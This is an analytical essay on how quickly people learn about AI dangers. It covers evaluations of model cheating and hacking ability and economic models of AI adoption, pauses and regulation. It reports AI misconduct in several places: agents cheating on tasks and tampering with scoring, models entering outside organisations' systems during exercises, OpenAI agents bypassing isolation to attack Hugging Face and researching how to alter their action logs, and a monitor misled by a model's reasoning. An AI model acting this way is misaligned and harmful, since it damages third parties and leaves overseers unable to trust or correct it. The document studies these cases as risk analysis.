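Even a reliable test result can go out of date when the next model arrives. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult group.

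A model's tendency to misbehave is harder to extrapolate than its ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. Differences this small could be due to chance. But METR, using different tasks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had evaluated before. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model "and not just raw capability". If so, a change in training could make the next model cheat much more or much less.

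This uncertainty can undo most of the reassurance from earlier tests when a new model arrives. Suppose tests have cut the probability that the current model is dangerous to 0.1 percent. The next model has a 70 percent chance of sharing the current model's disposition, and if it doesn't, the probability of danger goes back to 10 percent. Before anyone tests the new model, the probability that it is dangerous is therefore about 3 percent.

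### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs in total.

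In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic first described the incidents, on 30 July, as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. The later assessment rejected that reading. When researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1 percent of them that way. In one replay, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said so from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still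 acted against the targets about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Between July and September, closer study of the incidents changed how probable the facts looked under each explanation, though the facts themselves stayed the same. Similarly, new analysis did more than extra years of temperature data to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity.

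Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none of similar or worse severity. Seven runs in 481 million is a misleading failure rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

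The assessment should lower confidence in pre-release testing, since Anthropic's checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It should also raise estimates of how much damage a model can do just by pursuing its task too single-mindedly. It is much weaker evidence that models have hidden goals, because Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic has reasons to be lenient when assessing its own products, but METR is conducting an independent investigation with access to the transcripts and staff.

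### Cheating rates across models

The safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models, in December 2026. It measures cheating as the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

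Cheating rates varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Some developers also reduced cheating quickly. Claude Opus 5, which preceded Opus 5.5, cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0 and 19.5 percent.

Each model was run only five times per scenario, or roughly 125 times in total, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score amounts to about one instance of cheating. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which leaves the order of the best models uncertain. But the interval excludes Opus 5's score, so the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real.

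These results should weaken the belief that more capable agents inevitably cheat more, since some of the most capable models cheat least. They also give companies a good reason to prefer some agents over others. But even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times each day.

The tracker is much less informative about catastrophe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on small tasks is a sign of trouble where more is at stake. That is plausible, but good behaviour on small tasks is weaker evidence of safety, because a model might behave well on them in a dangerous world too. Testing agents alone can also miss how they behave in groups. Vaid found that agents which rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 34 percent cheated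 even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

### The hardest simulated network

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Specialists spent five months building the network with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

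EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Earlier in 2026, the first model to complete the institute's previous 32-step network test succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

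Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about a model's ability, because a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time is about 2,200 times as likely to achieve them as one that succeeds half the time. A few days of testing can therefore settle a question about capability more firmly than decades of temperature readings have settled the upper end of climate sensitivity.

But the answer applies to the conditions of the test. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

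The result should still change how organisations prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The result should also shorten estimates of how long a test stays useful. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer, and a test that every new model passes can't show which of them is more dangerous.

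### Knowing what AI can do, and what will happen

Learning about capability has been quick, but it has a limited effect on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe by 2100 requires AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and someone gives such AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by then and catastrophe a 10 percent chance. The 90 percent figure is close to what both the sceptics and the concerned group said in 2023. Discovering that the AI has arrived raises the probability of catastrophe only to 11 percent, because the estimate already treated its arrival as probable. An early arrival can matter more, as it did in the LEAP experts' estimates, because it leaves less time to prepare.

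When people respond to evidence about AI risk, they change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous systems will appear and a 50 percent chance that people will fail to contain them if they do, so the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. An alarming incident raises the first number to 40 percent but also prompts precautions that lower the second to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe is still 10 percent, even though people have learned a lot. Climate sensitivity, by contrast, doesn't change when governments respond to estimates of it.

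### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide while some of this evidence is strong and some is almost absent. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

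The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, has the same delay. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates all four Anthropic incidents and both Astra models. It concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. The report's leaders had already published an interim update in 2025 because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report" (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

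The dilemma is less severe for precautions that depend on capability, because tests can measure capability before a model's release. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming Astra model, and it tightened its security measures without waiting for proof. Such a rule lets a developer act on incomplete evidence, though the developer still chooses the threshold and judges whether the model has reached it.

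Acting only on evidence of actual harm is much slower. It can prevent a larger harm only if smaller ones come early enough for people to respond.

### Will warnings come in time?

The case for optimism is that flawed systems have so far failed visibly and often. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement on 21 July, and Anthropic reported its first three incidents on 30 July. METR published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. By then, members of Congress had demanded urgent action, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott,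 Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

If future systems become dangerous gradually, more incidents like these should give developers several chances to find the causes. The fall from 80 to 30 percent in Anthropic's simulated incident suggests that training can reduce a known problem within months, although Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Warnings may also not be enough, because they help only if people notice them and interpret them correctly. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, after its first search had missed it. Some new monitoring software would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions.

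Incidents may also become weaker warnings as they become more frequent. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which 40.7 percent involved negligible harm and 3.4 percent severe harm. The earlier near-miss example assumed that malfunctions were rare in the safe world. If minor malfunctions are common in both the safe and the dangerous world, another one is hardly evidence of danger, and people may reasonably pay it little attention.

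Given the 2026 record, further warnings about reckless, task-driven agents are very likely, because those agents have made little effort to avoid notice outside their tests. A warning is much less certain for a system that can tell when people are watching, because that system's behavior before a catastrophe could look the same as a safe system's.

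## Economic models of adopting AI while learning how dangerous it is

A few economists have recently modeled how fast a society should adopt AI while it is still learning about the dangers. Their recommendations conflict, mainly because in some models society can learn about the dangers by waiting, while in others it can learn only by using the technology.

### When time does the teaching

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage every year from then on.

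A planner starts with a probability μ that the disaster will eventually come. If it is coming, it has a hazard rate of λ a year. The planner learns only from quiet time, so μ falls as in the earlier survival calculations. A sector should use the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being locked in

where η is the chance that a sector using the technology at the time of the disaster can't switch back.

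In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year and η is one half. Both technologies start at the same quality, but the old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. After a disaster, the yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year.

By year 40, the new technology's advantage is worth 21 percent of a sector's annual output. If no disaster has occurred, μ has fallen to 3.3 percent, and the chance of being locked in during the coming year is 0.08 percent. But a sector with damage of 4.1 times its output would lose about 261 years' worth of output in present value if it were locked in. Its expected loss from lock-in over the coming year is therefore also 21 percent of annual output, which puts it at the point of switching. Less vulnerable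 sectors have already switched, and more vulnerable ones should wait until μ is lower.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption is gradual, starting in about year 18 and finishing in about year 43. They write that gradual adoption is best because it "enables greater learning", but in the model adoption has no effect on learning. Going slowly limits how much of the economy is exposed while learning continues at the same rate. Sectors can also adopt or abandon the technology freely until the disaster, so the planner's choice depends only on today's belief and not on the prospect of knowing more next year.

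### Faster and slower learning

Changing λ is a poor way to measure the effect of learning speed, because it also changes the danger. A lower λ makes years without a disaster less informative, but it also makes a disaster in any given year less likely. Adoption is complete in year 43 when λ is either 1 or 5 percent, but not until year 51 when λ is 2.5 percent.

The next table separates the two roles by keeping the hazard of a coming disaster at 5 percent a year and changing only how fast the planner's belief falls. Belief could fall faster than in the original example if harmless tests also kept finding nothing wrong. It could fall more slowly if developers kept replacing the technology with new versions, because old experience would then count for less.

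| Speed at which belief in the disaster falls | Adoption starts | Adoption is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Year 37 | Never (it levels off at 70% of sectors) |
| Half the original speed | Year 24 | Year 69 |
| Original speed | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| Twice the original speed | Year 13 | Year 26 |
| Four times the original speed | Year 9 | Year 16 |

Halving the speed of learning delays full adoption by 26 years, and doubling it brings full adoption forward by 17 years. Even without learning, some sectors eventually switch because the new technology gets so much better than the old one.

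The model's best-known result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a locked-in sector has more to lose. But the result depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, which gives the distant future great weight. If the discount rate is 6 percent instead of 4, the faster-improving technology is fully adopted sooner, in about 24 years rather than 31. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the result does not hold in sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefit.

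Their result about taxes is more directly about learning. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and a tax on using the technology can correct this. The right tax changes each year by roughly

growth rate of the new technology − λ(1 − μ)

In the example, learning initially lowers the tax by 4 percent a year, while growth raises it by 2.6 percent. The tax eventually fades only if λ exceeds the technology's growth rate. In Gerlagh and Liski's climate model, growth also outpaced learning for a long time.

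All of these results assume that the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. If a disaster is coming, it has a 60 percent chance of arriving before year 18, while no sector has adopted the technology and there is nothing to damage. The planner then learns for certain that the technology is dangerous without suffering any harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems fair for some kinds of fraud or cyberattack, but it is much less convincing for a harm that depends on millions of people relying on AI at once.

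### When only use does the teaching

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024; journal version 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that society learns whether AI is harmful only by adopting it, not by waiting. The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner chooses a share x of full adoption for the first period and, if AI is harmful, finds out with probability x.

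Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 25 percent. At 30 percent, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But if the planner can reverse adoption, adopting fully in the first period reveals the truth. There is a 70 percent chance that AI is safe, and knowing this adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in the second period, so the total is a gain of 0.43. The planner should adopt everywhere at once. In general, this is worthwhile as long as

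μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. In the example, the limit is 39 percent.

Irreversible adoption changes the answer, because the planner can't withdraw AI from the places that adopted it first. The expected payoff, if the planner goes on to adopt fully whenever no harm appears, is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because nothing is learned, and when x is 1, because nothing is left to decide. It is largest when half the economy adopts. The next table gives the best level of first-period adoption in the example.

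| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft. The formulas printed there differ in places, because of a sign error in one cut-off and a missing comparison with zero adoption in another.)

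Irreversibility greatly weakens the case for learning by doing but doesn't eliminate it. The prospect of learning makes an optimist more careful, and it leads a pessimist to adopt only if the probability of harm is between 25 and about 29 percent, compared with 25 to 39 percent when adoption is reversible.

Gans contrasts this with what he calls lab learning, where the planner can discover harm without any adoption. Lab learning has no effect on how much to adopt now if adoption is reversible, but it gives some optimists a reason to wait for the results if adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes most sense in this second case, and drug trials are a familiar example. Gans points out that laboratories are worse at finding harms that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for instance, might look harmless in a short trial but still change behaviour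 after everyone has it.

### How far the argument reaches for irreversible harm

Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares with the harms people feared from earlier information technology. His argument gets much weaker as the damage grows. If d is 1,000 times b, a planner who can't learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 0.1 percent. Learning from use raises this limit to 0.19 percent if adoption is reversible and to about 0.12 percent if it isn't. Someone who gives such a harm a 10 percent chance should not adopt in either case.

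The limits are low partly because the model has only one later period for using the knowledge. If the benefits of a safe technology continued forever, with each period still worth 0.9 times the one before, the reversible limit would rise to about 1 percent. That is ten times the limit without learning, but still well below the probabilities that many AI experts give.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes a trial's chance of revealing harm equals its share of full adoption. If 1 percent of the economy adopts AI, there is only a 1 percent chance of discovering a harm that exists. Small trials are then nearly useless, so the planner must choose between large experiments and none. Gans is less committed to this conclusion outside the model. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard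 to reverse, but recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give the value of a small trial its own parameter. A developer can release a system to a limited group of users before deciding on a full release. The chance that this produces useful information is

(number of users / number needed for certainty)^α

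where α is between 0 and 1. If certainty would take the whole population, a release to 1 percent of people has about a 10 percent chance of being informative when α is 0.5 and a 63 percent chance when α is 0.1. As α approaches 0, even a tiny trial is enough.

The best policy in the paper's model has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system needs a limited trial and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of a company holding back a system to learn about its risks.

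This seems the most realistic of the three accounts of learning, but the answer now depends on α, which surely differs between dangers. A few skilled testers can learn a lot about whether a model can break into computer networks, but they may learn very little about a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or about what happens when most of an economy depends on AI. For the last two dangers, α could be close to 1, and a limited release would reassure people more than it should.

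### Learning by doing and by waiting at once

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning. They picture a technology's history as a path on a chart, with time on the horizontal axis and the technology's level, meaning how far a firm has scaled it up, on the vertical axis. Moving right is learning by waiting, and moving up is learning by doing. The path can never go down, because they assume that scaling up is irreversible.

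What a society knows about AI's dangers depends on both its level of AI adoption and how much time has passed. A society that spends ten years at a low level and one that reaches a high level in a year each see things the other doesn't, so neither knows strictly more. A society that has reached the high level and also waited ten years knows at least as much as either. It may know more than the two combined, because some side effects appear only after a large system has been running for a long time.

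A firm chooses the adoption path, and a regulator tries to influence that choice. The firm may learn things that the regulator doesn't. It also takes more risk than society would like, because it captures more of the gains if the technology is good or bears less of the harm if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how much it likes risk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets a maximum level, equal to the level it would scale the technology to itself using only its own information. The firm can choose any level up to that maximum without paying anything. As the regulator learns, good news may raise the maximum faster and bad news can freeze it, but the limit can't bring the technology back down.

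Suppose, for example, that scaling up by one more step would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. The firm would gain 10 or lose 10 in the same two cases, so it wants to go ahead unless the chance of danger is above 50 percent. Going ahead benefits society on average only if that chance is below 25 percent. The regulator puts it at 20 percent, expects an average gain to society of 2, and allows the step.

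- If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it takes the step and society's expected gain is 2.
- Suppose the firm runs a private test that will leave it either 60 percent sure of danger (a one in three chance) or certain of safety. It stops after the bad result, and society's expected gain rises to 6.7.
- Suppose instead that the test will leave the firm either 40 percent sure of danger or certain of safety, with equal chances. It goes ahead either way, and society's expected gain is still 2.

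In the third case, society would have preferred the firm to stop after the bad result. But society does no worse on average than if the regulator had decided alone. A firm this willing to take risks slows down voluntarily only when it has learned something quite alarming, and then the delay benefits society too.

The speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. For any way the firm might learn, and any preferences of the kind described, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly. No other policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and in that case no one can do better than the regulator's own best plan. A different policy could still do better with a particular firm, for example by making it stop at 40 percent.

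Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. This matters because firms may not believe a rule that the regulator will later want to abandon.

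The guarantee covers mistakes about the firm, but it assumes the regulator's probabilities about the technology are correct. If the regulator puts the chance of danger at 20 percent when the evidence supports 60, the limit is too high and the theorem offers no protection. The regulator must also be able to observe how far the firm has scaled up and enforce the limit.

The theorem also doesn't settle whether the limit should be tight or loose. If information came only with time, the regulator would have good reason to keep a dangerous-looking technology at a low level until the information arrived. If it came only with scale, waiting would achieve nothing, and the regulator would have to choose between scaling up and abandoning the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo lean towards the value of scaling. In June 2026 they judged the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature, because more powerful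 systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. That was a reasonable reading of events so far, although a good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the following months also show that people learn some of these lessons through incidents.

### What a calculation with a known risk leaves out

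*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) analyzes how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. The model doesn't include learning. Each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a known chance of killing everyone, and society chooses the number of years in advance.

The best choice is to keep going until

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

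In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the left side is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10, and society should use AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10 times consumption. With logarithmic utility, which implies fairly mild aversion to risk, reaching that point takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so society should not use AI at all.

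The answer therefore flips somewhere between 1 and 2 percent, at about 1.7 percent. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up" and adds that the plausible range surely includes both. (With stronger aversion to risk the choice at 1 percent is much more cautious, at 4.5 years of use and a 4 percent chance of extinction.)

When the decision is this sensitive to the risk, learning the risk can be worth more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent a year, and utility is logarithmic. Without knowing which, society does best to use AI for about seven and a half years, which raises expected welfare by only 0.6 percent. If it could learn the true risk first, it would use AI for 40 years at 1 percent and not at all at 2 percent, and the average gain would be 5.9 percent. At a discount rate of 4 percent, it would be worth waiting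 up to about 57 years to learn the risk with certainty.

The prospect of learning more about the risk favours delay only if we can do so without using AI. If we could learn only by using AI and surviving, 69 years of survival would only double the odds that the annual risk is 1 percent rather than 2. Over those years, the chance of extinction would be 50 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent and 75 percent if it is 2. The same uncertainty can therefore justify decades of waiting or none, depending on where the information comes from. A calculation that treats the risk as known gives the same answer in both cases. Jones also notes that delay could be optimal if safety work lowers the risk in the meantime.

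### How fast do the models assume people learn?

| Model | Source of learning | Speed of learning | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Quiet time | Hazard of 5% a year if a disaster is coming | Assumed |
| Gans | Use | Chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full adoption | Assumed |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Use and time | None specified | The theorems hold for any speed |
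| Jones | None | Zero | The risk is treated as known |

None of the four papers estimates a learning speed from data. Acemoglu and Lensman take their range of growth rates from a consultancy's forecast and base the initial 20 percent on a survey of AI experts, doubling the median risk of existential catastrophe. But for λ they assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The replication package, *Code for: Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), lists code for drawing the figures but no dataset.

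*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a later model in which the unknown is how much protection safety research provides. Its numbers also come from forecasters' judgments.

The assumed rate of 5 percent a year is fast by the standards of the climate literature. It implies a 39 percent chance per decade of discovering a coming disaster, and is about five times the rate in Gerlagh and Liski's model. Their rate, unlike this one, came from a published range.

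## Whether learning can arrive before the choice is irreversible

Knowledge has to arrive while people can still prevent the harm, and they also need time to act on it. Waiting for evidence therefore works only if

learning time + response time < time until people can no longer undo the choice

The response time is how long it takes to turn knowledge into protection, for example by passing laws, replacing power stations or retraining AI models.

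### A simple model of the deadline

Suppose that decisive evidence of a real danger arrives at a constant rate of m a year, so that it takes 1/m years on average. If T years remain before the harm becomes irreversible and a response takes R years, the evidence has to arrive within T − R years. The chance that people still don't know about a real danger by then is

exp(−m(T − R))

If the choice becomes irreversible in five years and responding takes two, people have three years to learn. Evidence that takes 20 years to arrive on average will come too late 86 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for evidence that takes one year on average.

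The best policy also depends on the prior and the loss. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, the disaster would cost 100, and a precaution that prevents it costs 4. People can take the precaution now, or wait and take it only if evidence arrives in time.

| Average time for evidence to arrive | Cost of precaution now | Expected cost of acting only on evidence |
|---|---|---|
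| 20 years | 4 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 4 | 3.9 |
| 1 year | 4 | 0.9 |

The ranking reverses when evidence takes about three years on average to arrive. A slow response can cancel the benefit of fast learning. If the response took four years instead of two, evidence that takes one year on average would arrive too late 37 percent of the time, and the loss from acting only on evidence would again be 3.9.

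This comparison slightly understates the value of waiting. A planner who knew the deadline could wait until the last useful moment and then take the precaution even without evidence. That would cost no more than acting at once, and the planner might learn something in the meantime. The case for early precaution therefore depends on not knowing the deadline, or on the precaution becoming more expensive or less effective with time.

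Uncertainty about the deadline does the most harm when learning is fast. Suppose the time left is equally likely to be three or seven years, rather than certain to be five. The chance that evidence expected to take one year arrives too late rises from 5 to 19 percent, because the three-year deadline leaves only one year to learn. For evidence expected to take 20 years, the chance hardly changes.

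### When a pause in development pays

The same calculation gives a different result when people delay development instead of precaution. Suppose a developer is about to release a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and each year of delay loses benefits worth 1. A three-year pause then loses benefits worth 3. If decisive evidence takes one year on average to arrive during the pause, the expected loss falls from 10 to 0.5, so the pause is well worthwhile. If the evidence takes 20 years on average, the expected loss falls only to 8.6, which is a smaller gain than the benefits lost.

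What matters is how fast evidence arrives during the pause itself, which may be much slower than when developers are building new systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this reasoning to explain why he now wants AI development to slow down. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so extra time to study them would have revealed little about more dangerous systems. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

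His argument is plausible, and the break-ins of 2026 gave researchers a good deal to study. But the argument has no obvious stopping point, since next year's models will probably be even more informative.

A pause can also be worthwhile when people learn nothing about how dangerous AI is, as long as they use the time to build protection. Better security and better methods of controlling models reduce the loss if AI is dangerous, whether or not anyone has found out that it is.

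### How much time is left?

Learning about the climate takes decades, and so does the harm. If people had 50 years and needed 20 of them to respond, evidence that takes 20 years on average would come too late to act on 22 percent of the time. The climate also has no single deadline, because each year of emissions adds some long-lasting warming. Late knowledge is therefore less valuable but seldom useless, which partly explains why Kelly and Tan's simulated planner could halve its insurance against a high climate sensitivity.

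Estimates for AI are much shorter, though they refer to different events. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic warned in a June report that AI might design and train its own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that progressing from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental tasks would take 18 months at full speed.

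Others expect real-world conditions to slow AI progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan argues that systems such as self-driving cars must fail in real conditions before developers can fix them. Waiting for those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The LEAP experts also assign most of their probability to slower progress.

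None of these estimates is a date for irreversible harm. People may still be able to correct or switch off an AI that outperforms them at research, but they could also lose the ability to recall a dangerous model before AI reaches that level, for instance if someone stole a copy.

If 18 months remained and a response took six months, evidence that takes a year on average to arrive would come too late 37 percent of the time. That risk is higher than in the climate example, even though the evidence arrives twenty times faster. So if the short estimates are right, fast experiments on AI are not enough to make waiting safe. People who think those estimates are probably wrong should still give them some weight.

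The response time is easier to change than the deadline. One company can postpone a training run within weeks. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still outlining principles for a law. Governments that want to wait for evidence could respond faster by agreeing in advance on what they will do and giving inspectors access before anything goes wrong.

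### Promising safety without knowing how well safety research works

If a pause is meant to build protection, its value depends on how quickly safety research produces that protection, which nobody has measured. Gan uses the model of risk ceilings mentioned earlier to ask what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate.

The regulator makes two promises. The monthly hazard of losing control of AI will never exceed a ceiling, and no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise stands for the lead over a foreign rival, which might otherwise overtake. A lab divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and

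hazard = (hazard of running the current model + hazard of building a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. In the main version of the model, knowledge gained on early models protects later ones just as well.

In Gan's numerical scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about a 4.8 percent monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times as high, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power goes to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

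However, if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the required research takes more than 30 months and no policy can keep both promises. This is the same timing condition as before, except that it depends on acquiring a required amount of knowledge rather than making a single discovery.

Gan proposes a policy that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the original development schedule then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab uses the rest for safety. Under this policy, the lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would let it keep both between 57 and 69 percent.

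At the 69 percent bound, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent assumes the original, higher productivity, so the comparison if anything understates the reduction in risk. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The ceiling contributes less to the reduction in risk than one might expect, because a lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

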